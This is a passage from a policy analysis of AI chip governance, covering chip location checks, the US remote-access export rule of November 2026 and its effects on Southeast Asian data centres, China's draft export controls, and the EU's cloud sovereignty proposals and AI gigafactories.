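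China's government made a similar accusation before any such law existed. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). A year later, Beijing called the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's opposition is unsurprising, since it benefits when chips get past American controls, but buyers in other countries may share its distrust.

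Supporters expect tracking to help exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions, which push customers towards Chinese suppliers, and generous sales, which make smuggling easier. If BIS could see where chips were, it could approve more sales. The June amendment asks Commerce to recommend whether to relax controls for chips that carry a security mechanism. Malaysia could gain from such a change, because it buys many American chips and Washington suspects that some of them are diverted. But the amendment doesn't require Commerce to relax controls, so buyers would get the tracking without any guarantee of easier licences.

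Companies that track shipments of sensitive technology also back the bill (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). They would presumably gain business from it. They could also help cover the period before a chip is switched on, when response-time checks don't work.

### The location of a chip and the location of its user

A location check shows where a chip is but not who is using it. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Jakarta would pass every test because they are where the supplier sent them, even though the user works in Shanghai. Chinese companies may get at least as much compute from lawful rental abroad as from smuggling, so even a perfect location check would leave much of their access to American chips untouched. It might also increase rental, because buyers who could no longer get smuggled chips would look for other sources. Finding out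 who uses a chip requires cloud companies to check their customers.

### Registers and monitored sites in international agreements

Some proposals for international agreements to limit the training of dangerous AI models would also use location checks, to help each government verify that the others were not training such models in secret. Governments could enter every advanced chip in an international register with its owner and location, or gather chips at a limited number of sites for inspectors to monitor. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test the necessary tools early, and think that response-time checks could start within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years.

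A register for a treaty would have to cover far more than the Chip Security Act does, including chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is, and Huawei's chips in China. The June amendment excludes chips inside the United States and makes even a record of exported chips optional. Some existing chips might not qualify for a treaty register, because the 2025 study judges that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably too weak, so an owner might be able to remove the location check. China would also be unlikely to trust landmark servers that Nvidia runs, so the parties would need servers that they operate jointly or that each can inspect.

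The register would have to be almost complete. If it missed 1 percent of the 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, the missing 200,000 H100e could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a week at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. One hidden cluster of that size could defeat a treaty, whereas an export control can succeed by making smuggling slow and expensive.

Response-time checks can confirm that a registered chip is where it should be, but they can't find one that nobody registered. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on the facilities the government had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. The IAEA later began to use a much broader range of information about each country. For AI chips, the best place to start would be the factory. TSMC makes almost all leading AI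 chips, so inspectors could register most new ones before they were sold, though they would need similar access to Chinese factories.

Monitored sites would reduce the number of places to check, but chips would have to be located more precisely. A server on the public internet can rarely locate a chip to within less than a few hundred kilometres, which is too coarse to tell one building from another. If a server inside the site received a reply after a tenth of a millisecond, the chip would have to be within 15 kilometres. Inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody moved the server and that no chips left the building unnoticed. For this kind of work at nuclear sites, the IAEA uses cameras in tamper-evident housings, and inspectors can also use laser scanners that detect movement around guarded material.

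## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the United States began to control who uses advanced AI chips abroad as well as who receives them. Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to any foreign data centre they know will provide a large amount of compute to Chinese companies. They also need one for most sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the tenants are. Until then, ByteDance, INF Tech and other Chinese companies had lawfully rented chips they could not buy.

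### Earlier attempts to control rental

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address and payment details, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department relied on the president's emergency economic powers, which a January 2021 executive order had invoked against foreign hackers who rent American servers.

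The proposal would have given the US government information about rentals while leaving most of them legal. It applied only to American providers and their resellers, so an Indonesian telecoms company that rented out its own Nvidia chips would not have had to report its rentals. The Biden administration left office a year later without issuing a final rule.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS license remote access under the Export Control Reform Act, as it already licenses exports. The House text covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, including through a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's location. The House passed an earlier version in 2024 and the current one in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill was still not law in early December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the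 chip research firm SemiAnalysis, listed it among upcoming legislation. Unlike the November rule, the bill would cover chips in Virginia as well as in Johor. But BIS would still have to decide which kinds of access need a licence.

### Megaspeed and the making of the rule

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS was already mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas in the summer of 2026. The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had drawn attention to the practice.

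Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider, then put chip rental on the front pages. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 chips at the company's sites. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the missing chips after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many were there.

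Nvidia has reportedly halted AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia (Bonifacic, 2026).

The rule came out within days of the resignation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the National Security Council and the Treasury ordered and wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported shortly before that the measure could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. The scandal probably hastened a rule that was already in preparation, and may explain why the White House and the Treasury took over the drafting.

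Megaspeed also exposed a weakness in the headquarters test. A company based in Singapore passes that test even if a Chinese customer lends it money and uses its chips. BIS could have asked whether Alibaba was in effect the owner, but answering that takes a long investigation. The new rule also depends on who the customer is, so BIS no longer has to prove who really owns the provider.

### What needs a licence

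The rule includes a worldwide end-use control. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country, and most of them are Chinese. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking who the data centre's customers are.

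A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP. Indirect access counts, so the rule still applies if a Chinese company rents through a middleman and the supplier knows about the arrangement. BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of approval or denial.

BIS also tried to stop companies from splitting a large cluster into small ones. Morrison Foerster says the 12 million TPP can be at one site or spread across "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute they rent to Chinese customers from the rest. It also advises the industry to comment on how BIS adds up the total, which could matter a lot to a provider with many small Chinese customers.

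The control still applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the owner, operator or other party making the change needs a licence. Data centres that provided such a service before the rule was published must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

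BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it considers them less of a security threat. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations. It could be hard to enforce, because the same chips can also train language models. A cloud provider would need to know what its customers are running, which they generally expect to keep private.

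The rule's other main part requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if BIS receives the required monthly reports, but they are still subject to the worldwide control on Chinese tenants.

| Data centre's owner and location | Chinese tenants above 12 million TPP? | Licence for new chips |
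|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | No | Not needed, but monthly reports |
| American company in Malaysia | Yes | Needed because of the tenants |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | No | Needed because of the country |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | Needed for both reasons |
| Japanese company in Japan | No | Not needed |
| Japanese company in Japan | Yes | Needed because of the tenants |

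Some evidence beyond the court cases also supports the concern about diversion. Nanos and colleagues say SemiAnalysis's data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If all of them were Blackwells drawing 2 kilowatts each, that would be 750,000 chips, or about 1.9 million H100e. The total would be lower if many were older chips, which do less work per watt. Even so, SemiAnalysis's figure suggests more smuggling than Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e, although it may also cover much of 2026.

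### How large 12 million TPP is

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equal to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

At 2.5 H100e each, that is about 303 Blackwells. Four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks hold 288 chips, just under the threshold, and a fifth rack takes the total over it.

INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta, one of the smaller known rentals, comes to

2,304 × 2.5 × 15,832 ≈ 91 million TPP,

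or 7.6 times the threshold. Tencent's contract in Japan comes to about 50 times the threshold, and the cluster that ByteDance planned with Aolani in Malaysia to nearly 120 times. BIS did not need to set the number this low to catch the famous deals. At 50 million TPP, it would still have caught all three.

The low threshold makes more sense as a limit on training. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 758 H100s would need more than five years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. But they could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. With a threshold ten times higher, that run would have taken about two weeks. BIS has therefore made it impractical to train a current frontier model on an unlicensed rental, but a company willing to wait several months could still train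 something like the best Chinese model of late 2024.

Ordinary customers would usually stay well below the threshold. Renting 758 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour each would cost about $13 million a year, more than most companies would spend on a chatbot or a fraud detector. A Chinese car maker could rent several hundred chips in Singapore for its regional business without crossing the threshold.

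A developer could also try to rent 700 H100e at each of ten data centres. The sites would probably count as linked if it connected them to train one model, but might not if it used them separately to answer requests from different countries. Even then, the words "balance workloads" could cover software that sends each request to the least busy site. This makes the rule stricter for training than for inference, which is easier to divide between sites.

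### Why BIS regulates the supply of chips

BIS had maintained for years that renting out compute was not an export, so the rule does something narrower than treat remote access as an export, which is how news reports often describe it. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces BIS's position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A customer who logs in to a computer receives the results of calculations, while the machine and its controlled technology stay where they are. Wiley concludes that the new rule "materially narrows" the position but does not entirely overturn it.

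The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods and technology, and BIS attached its new condition to those events. When Nvidia or a server maker ships a chip to Johor, the shipment is clearly an export or re-export, and BIS has long been able to restrict such shipments based on what the buyer will do with the goods. It did this in 2022 for chips going into Chinese supercomputers. The new condition forbids using the chips to provide too much compute to a Chinese company without a licence.

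The rule on later changes of use applies even if the chip does not move, because American regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user. If a Malaysian provider replaces a local bank with ByteDance as its main tenant, BIS can treat the change as a transfer that needs a licence.

This reasoning is weaker for a rental that began before November 19, because the use has not changed and nobody is shipping anything. That may be why BIS threatens these data centres with future export restrictions instead of an immediate penalty for the rental. The threat is still serious, because a provider that cannot buy new chips or replace broken ones will soon lose customers.

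BIS also narrowed an exception that might have exempted some servers. Foreign-made products normally fall outside American export rules if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of their value. Suppliers cannot use that exception when they know a product will end up serving Chinese customers above the threshold.

The rule took effect on publication, although the public has until January 19, 2027, to comment. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that the department relied on the 2018 Act to skip the usual consultation. The Act also exempts BIS from most of the court review that other agencies face, so a company that thinks BIS has interpreted "transfer" too broadly would struggle to challenge the rule in court.

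### The dispute over earlier rentals

Morrison Foerster objects that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. These facilities contain chips worth billions of dollars. If selling those chips broke the law, the sellers and owners could face penalties regardless of what they do now.

The evidence favours the companies that only rented out chips they owned. BIS had twice told the industry that its rules did not cover cloud computing. Wiley states that, before November 2026, American export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where exporting the chips themselves would have required a licence.

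Some deals are more doubtful because, as BIS points out, a licence was already needed to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in a D:5 country. A supplier that filled a building for one Chinese tenant, with that tenant's money, might struggle to show that the chips were really for the Singapore company named on the invoice. Megaspeed's reported loan from Alibaba raises this question. A court would have to look at who controlled the chips in each case and could not rely on a general statement about rental.

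### First effects on shipments and loans

Suppliers went further than the rule required. On November 26 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that they could not ship existing orders, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

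Part of the trouble was uncertainty about how to apply for a licence. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) cites an executive who told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on this. Nvidia was probably also more cautious because its sales to Megaspeed were already under investigation.

Lenders reacted almost as quickly. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, reports that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays or extra reviews, or lost lenders, but that nobody had reported a cancelled deal. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes four loans that total almost the same amount. Checks on a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres were postponed, and one bank dropped out of a $372 million loan to Digital Halo. Aolani, ByteDance's partner in Malaysia, faced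 more questions about a $480 million loan, and a credit fund withdrew from a $300 million loan to a data centre in Thailand.

The Bridge loan accounts for 85 percent of the total, so a decision on that one project could change the total considerably. The four loans together make up about 16 percent of the region's data centre lending, which CFi.CN puts at $49 billion. The effect extends beyond these four loans. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that lenders increasingly want proof of an American export licence before a borrower can draw money to buy chips. A provider may therefore have to wait for BIS to grant a licence before it can pay for the chips, which cost more than anything else in the building. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data centre supplier, has paused its plan to list its shares in the United States.

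The largest estimate of the damage is $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. It appears in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a December 5 news summary whose only source is *No Red Flags*, which the firm SemiAnalysis had published the day before. The firm based the number on its own tracking of deals. The total is about five times the reported cost of ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani, so a handful of large projects could account for all of it.

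The estimate is a poor measure of permanent losses, because a delayed contract may go ahead once a licence arrives. Adding it to the $7.8 billion in loans could count some projects twice, since a stalled loan and a stalled cloud contract can belong to the same project. Nanos and colleagues also mention a figure of about $11 billion, but it comes from trade statistics for 2026 and does not measure the rule's effects.

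### What changes for the host countries

The destination rule favours American owners. An American hyperscaler with no large Chinese tenants can keep sending chips to Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian provider there needs one even if all its customers are Malaysian. If licences are slow, local providers may have to sell their sites or lease the buildings to American companies. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

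For most countries, the new rule is much less restrictive than the quotas it replaced. India, Poland and Switzerland no longer face the prospect of a cap, and their companies can generally buy chips freely if they avoid large Chinese tenants. Malaysia's position is less clear because it no longer faces the Diffusion Rule's quota but has also lost the allowance that the quota would have provided, and each purchase by a local company now depends on a US government decision.

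Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI compute at existing and new data centres in Southeast Asia, with Malaysia hit hardest, according to iNews24's South Korean report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore's government was reviewing the rule two days before it took effect.

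Other customers may replace part of the lost demand. Compute is scarce, and an American AI developer might want a finished data centre in Johor. But the owner of a project designed around one huge Chinese tenant cannot replace that tenant quickly, and lenders will not count on a new one until they see the contract.

BIS has also given host governments a reason to check tenants themselves. It warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export rules. Malaysia was already considering a law to monitor its data centres and chips. Such a law could help Malaysian companies obtain licences, but Malaysian officials would have to enforce an American policy against Malaysia's own customers.

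### What changes for Chinese developers

The rule could affect China greatly because rented chips make up a substantial part of its compute. If Chinese companies lost all the foreign compute in ChinaTalk's central estimate, their total would fall by more than a third, from about 2.8 million H100e to 1.8 million. Using King's lower bound for rentals, 670,000 H100e, the loss would be about 27 percent. Chinese developers would lose some of their best chips, so their capacity to train advanced models might fall by a larger percentage.

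They will probably lose less than that at first. Existing services can continue until February 2027, BIS may license some of them, and recommendation systems are exempt. A landlord that doesn't need more American chips might ignore the deadline. Doing so would be a poor long-term plan for a cloud company, but it could suit a firm set up to serve a single Chinese customer.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train models in China and run them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This would reverse the earlier pattern of training abroad on better chips. Inference suits overseas sites because it can be spread across many that are small enough to stay under the rule's threshold. But developers would have to train on Huawei's chips, the limited range that Nvidia may sell to China, or smuggled chips. All three are scarce, and smuggled chips are illegal under American law.

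Chinese companies could also rent computing power in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that these companies may lawfully build data centres there and use them from abroad. The new rule does not cover deliveries inside the United States. Fear of American surveillance may deter some companies, but the rule, although intended as a security measure, makes it harder for a Chinese developer to rent a large cluster in Malaysia than in Texas. The Remote Access Security Act could remove this difference.

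### China's own draft controls

On October 16, 2026, a month before the American rule, China's commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export would need permission, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public in open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk reports that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

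The United States restricts the chips that a Chinese company can use abroad, and China would restrict which models the company can run on them. Suppose a developer in Shanghai trains a closed model at home and wants to serve Indonesian customers from a data centre in Jakarta. The developer would need China's permission to deploy the model there if it is on China's list, and the data centre would need US permission for new chips if the job needs more than 758 H100e. The developer could avoid both requirements by serving Indonesians from China, but replies would be slower and its domestic chips would carry a greater load.

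Many leading Chinese models would be less affected because their developers publish the weights. An Indonesian company can download such a model and run it on its own chips. The American rule would not apply either, as long as the Indonesian company is the real user and is not running the model on behalf of the Chinese developer. The two measures therefore give Chinese developers an extra reason to keep publishing their weights.

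### The case for the rule and the case against

The first argument for the rule is that export controls should treat rented chips the same way as owned ones. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies because the models trained on them could help China's armed forces and intelligence services. BIS mentions weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A developer gets the same model whether it owns the chips or rents them, so a control that covered only ownership mostly changed where the training took place. The rule also leaves the hardware with foreign owners, who can rent it to anyone else.

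Parekh (2026), in *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, replies that the US government had good reasons for choosing the rental system it is now closing. Rental brought in revenue and kept the chips outside China. A tenant's access can also end with the contract, whereas a chip smuggled into China can't be recovered. If the rule leads Chinese companies to buy more smuggled chips instead of renting, the United States would lose its ability to observe their access.

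The strength of this objection depends on what Chinese companies can use instead. In the short run they have few substitutes, since Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and smugglers would need to move several hundred thousand more H100e to make up for the lost rental. The rule should therefore slow Chinese developers for a year or two, if BIS enforces it. In the longer run, losing rental gives them and their government a stronger reason to pay for domestic chips, even bad ones. But China was already trying hard to replace Nvidia when rental was legal, so the added incentive may be modest.

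The case against the destination rule is stronger, because the rule affects every non-American buyer in five countries, and most of them have no connection with China. Nvidia's halt shows how quickly a licensing requirement can stop lawful trade when nobody knows how to apply. BIS could reduce the damage by publishing clear instructions and quickly approving uncontroversial local projects, but that would require staff, and BIS is already short of people to investigate smuggling.

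Enforcement of the worldwide control depends heavily on chip exporters and data centres, which BIS expects to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A large cloud company can do this when ByteDance's name is on the contract, but it is much harder when the customer is a new firm in Singapore with two employees, a vague business plan and enough money to rent 5,000 chips. The provider would have to examine where the firm's money comes from and who logs in, and then turn away a customer worth tens of millions of dollars a year because of a suspicion.

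## The European Union: rules on whose cloud may be used

The European Union is considering limits on which cloud providers its public bodies may use, whereas the American remote-access rule limits which customers a data centre may serve. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the EU limits in June 2026 as part of the Cloud and AI Development Act. The EU also plans to help pay for up to seven large AI data centres, which it calls AI gigafactories.

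Both measures respond to Europe's dependence on American companies. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there since. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than 70 percent. The United States and China together have about 82 percent of the world's AI compute. The EU has less than 18 percent, since the remainder also includes Britain, Japan, the Gulf and Southeast Asia. This figure counts American-owned chips on EU soil as European.

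### Why location inside the EU does not settle control

A European ministry that keeps its files in Frankfurt or Dublin may be renting the storage from an American company. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires such a company to hand over data it controls when it receives a valid warrant or similar order, even if the data is on a server abroad. This includes data held by a European subsidiary if the American parent can access it. The company can contest an order in an American court, but the ministry may never learn of the order because the court can require secrecy.

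An American order could also stop a service. The legal publication Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to make the AI developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models nine days after the Commission presented its proposal, and that the models returned on July 1. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* describes the suspension as a concrete demonstration of the dependence that worried European policymakers. A European company whose product was built on either model would have lost access to that model for almost three weeks.

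Export controls are less suited to cutting off ordinary cloud storage, since BIS has long held that renting out a computer is not an export. Sanctions are more direct, because they can bar American companies from providing any service to a named person or organisation.

### Four levels of sovereign cloud

The draft law uses the word "sovereignty" and its variants 72 times but does not define it (Szczepanski, 2026, *72 mentions of "sovereignty," zero definitions*). The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) provide a working definition by setting out four "assurance levels" for cloud services. Providers would assess themselves for level 1, and independent auditors would check levels 2 to 4.

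| Level | Can a foreign-controlled provider qualify? | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Provider established in the EU; equipment and data there unless the customer wants otherwise |
| 2 | Yes, if it can prevent foreign access and disruption | Staff and technical support in the EU |
| 3 | Only if the Commission has recognised the controlling country | Staff are EU citizens |
| 4 | No | Staff are EU citizens; no foreign control over the software's development |

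Level 1 would let Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate much as they do now. It would exclude providers from countries that require companies to report software flaws to the government before anyone is known to have exploited them. This condition seems aimed at China, which has such a law.

Level 2 is the difficult one for American companies. The annex expressly allows foreign-controlled providers at the first two levels, so Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) goes too far in concluding that the CLOUD Act stops every US provider from legally meeting the EU's standards. But at level 2 these providers must show that no foreign government can get customers' data, and that their owners cannot make them apply foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise. Encryption can help with the first requirement, because a provider has nothing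 readable to hand over if only the customer holds the key. This works well for stored files but less well for AI, since a chip normally has to decrypt data before a model can process it. It is harder to see how a subsidiary could promise to ignore American sanctions that bind its parent.

The EU's idea of control is broader than the American headquarters test. Auditors would trace shareholders to the ultimate owners and look for veto rights, board seats, and commercial or financial links that give an outsider influence. They would question Megaspeed's reported loan from Alibaba, for example.

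None of the four levels covers hardware, so a provider could reach level 4 with a building full of Nvidia chips, as long as Europeans controlled the company and the software.

### Which buyers the Act would bind

The Act would apply mainly to public buyers. Each member state would have to identify the public activities that use cloud services and help preserve public order, in fields such as health, energy, policing, justice and defence. It would then assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4, and the Commission could change a level it thought inappropriate. All other public bodies would need at least level 1. A body whose current provider did not meet the required level would have up to 12 months to switch to one that did.

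A public body could depart from these rules if no recognised service met its needs, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would bring "disproportionate cost". The draft sets no threshold for disproportionate cost, so a reluctant ministry could use this exception often. Private companies in critical sectors could carry out similar assessments voluntarily. The Commission could later make the assessments compulsory for some of these companies and specify how they must reduce the risks.

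In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) predict that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European providers. That seems right for activities that stay at level 1. The effect on the market depends heavily on how many activities governments assign to levels 3 and 4, which nobody knows yet.

None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for adoption. The Act would apply a year after it entered into force, and governments would have that year to finish their first assessments. With the 12-month transition, some public bodies might not have to leave an American provider until the end of 2029.

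*Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), from the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, records a negative second opinion on the analysis behind the proposal. The board, which reviews the evidence for new EU laws, approved a revised version in May 2026 but asked for further improvements.

### The AI gigafactories

The Act would also make it easier to build data centres, with the aim of tripling EU capacity in five to seven years, but the main plan for adding AI chips is the gigafactories. In July 2026, EuroHPC, a joint supercomputing body of the EU and participating countries, opened the competition to build them. The *CfT AIGF Tender Specifications* (2026) set minimum sizes, measured in H100-equivalents, and maximum EU contributions.

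| | Medium site (4 planned) | Large site (3 planned) | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute, first phase | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e | 220,000 H100e |
| Minimum compute after expansion | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 600,000 H100e |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Further EU money, at most | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, which would bring public funding to about €10 billion. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) puts expected private investment at more than €20 billion. A total of €30 billion is plausible for this much compute. At the reported price of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, 600,000 H100e of chips and servers would cost about $17 billion, excluding buildings and power connections.

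But only the first €1 billion of EU funding comes from the current budget. The other €4 billion is uncertain because it depends on the next budget, which begins in 2028. The EU and the governments would use the public money to buy computing time for researchers, public bodies and small companies, rather than give the builders grants. That guaranteed income should make it easier for the builders to borrow. Eighteen member states have agreed to buy time jointly, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. They include Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, but not the Netherlands.

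Bidding has gone slowly. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the EU had moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3 after receiving no offers. The absence of offers was weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. In November, five companies including Nokia and the Swedish telecoms group Telia announced a joint bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). By then, EuroHPC JU had extended the deadline for medium sites again, to February 4, 2027, because some governments had not finished their budgets (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The winners should begin operating within 18 months of signing contracts in 2027, so the first gigafactory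 could open in the second half of 2028.

The seven gigafactories together would start with about an eighth of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and would have about a third of it after expansion. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana already had more than twice their combined first-phase compute in 2025. If OpenAI's compute only doubled each year, half its recent rate of growth, it would reach about 14 million H100e by the end of 2028, and the first phase of the gigafactories would equal less than 2 percent of that.

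A single large site could still train a serious model. Running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 40,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about ten weeks using the 16-bit numbers common in training, or about five weeks using 8-bit numbers. The developer would need the whole site for that time, and far more compute for the experiments beforehand. But the gigafactories are supposed to serve many users at once.

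The sovereignty conditions also have a large exception. A European-controlled company must lead each project, and EU-based staff must run its core systems, out of reach of foreign law. But the builders may rent capacity to large "anchor customers", including American hyperscalers, whose own services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Microsoft could rent part of a gigafactory and resell it to European companies with much the same legal risks as today, although the operators must screen the final users of all the capacity, including any that Microsoft rents. The exception makes financial sense because banks will lend against a hyperscaler's promise of years of rent. But public money could then help build data centres for the companies Europe wants to depend on less.

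### The AI Act and models trained elsewhere

The EU already regulates AI models through its AI Act, which some critics blame for driving AI investment away. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, depend on where a company sells a model. A developer that puts such a model on the EU market must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

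These duties apply to models sold in the EU, wherever they were trained. A French company that moved its training to Texas would still have to meet them unless it also stopped selling the model in Europe. A model trained in Sweden but sold only in America would not be subject to them. The Act therefore gives developers little reason to put their chips outside the EU. Copyright is a partial exception. Courts usually apply the law of the country where the copying took place, so a developer may still prefer to train where that law is more lenient.

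The timing also counts against the critics' explanation, because European providers lost half their share of the cloud market between 2017 and 2022, before the AI Act existed.

Electricity is a more direct cost. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which recommended a cloud and AI law, found that European companies paid two to three times as much for power as American ones. If power cost 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour in Europe, a Blackwell chip that needs 2 kilowatts would cost an extra 20 cents an hour to run, or about 4 percent of its rent, assuming $2 an hour per H100e. This is a disadvantage, but a customer with a good reason to be in Europe could pay the extra cost.

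Waiting for a grid connection can cost far more than higher electricity prices. A site with 100,000 H100e would earn about $1.75 billion a year at the same rent, while the more expensive power would add about $70 million a year to its costs. The income lost in a one-year delay would therefore equal the extra cost of electricity over 25 years. The owner's actual loss would be smaller because it could postpone buying the chips, but its customers would probably go elsewhere. The Commission evidently sees delay as a serious problem, since the proposed Act would require governments to designate zones with faster permits and better planning for grid connections.

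Capital may be the largest difference. OpenAI alone reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while the EU has so far committed €1 billion to the gigafactories. Regulation could contribute indirectly if it discouraged people from founding AI companies in Europe, because those companies would be natural customers for European data centres. But that effect would add to shortages of power and money that would exist even without the AI Act.

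### Benefits and costs of the sovereignty rules

The best argument for the rules is that European ownership helps keep services running, even when every chip is American. If the US government ordered an American cloud company to stop serving a European ministry, the ministry could lose its systems the same day. A European cloud company that could no longer buy American chips would still be able to use the ones it had. If about 0.45 percent failed each year, as at the American supercomputing centre, about 98 percent would still work after five years. They would be increasingly out of date, but the ministry would have time to find another supplier.

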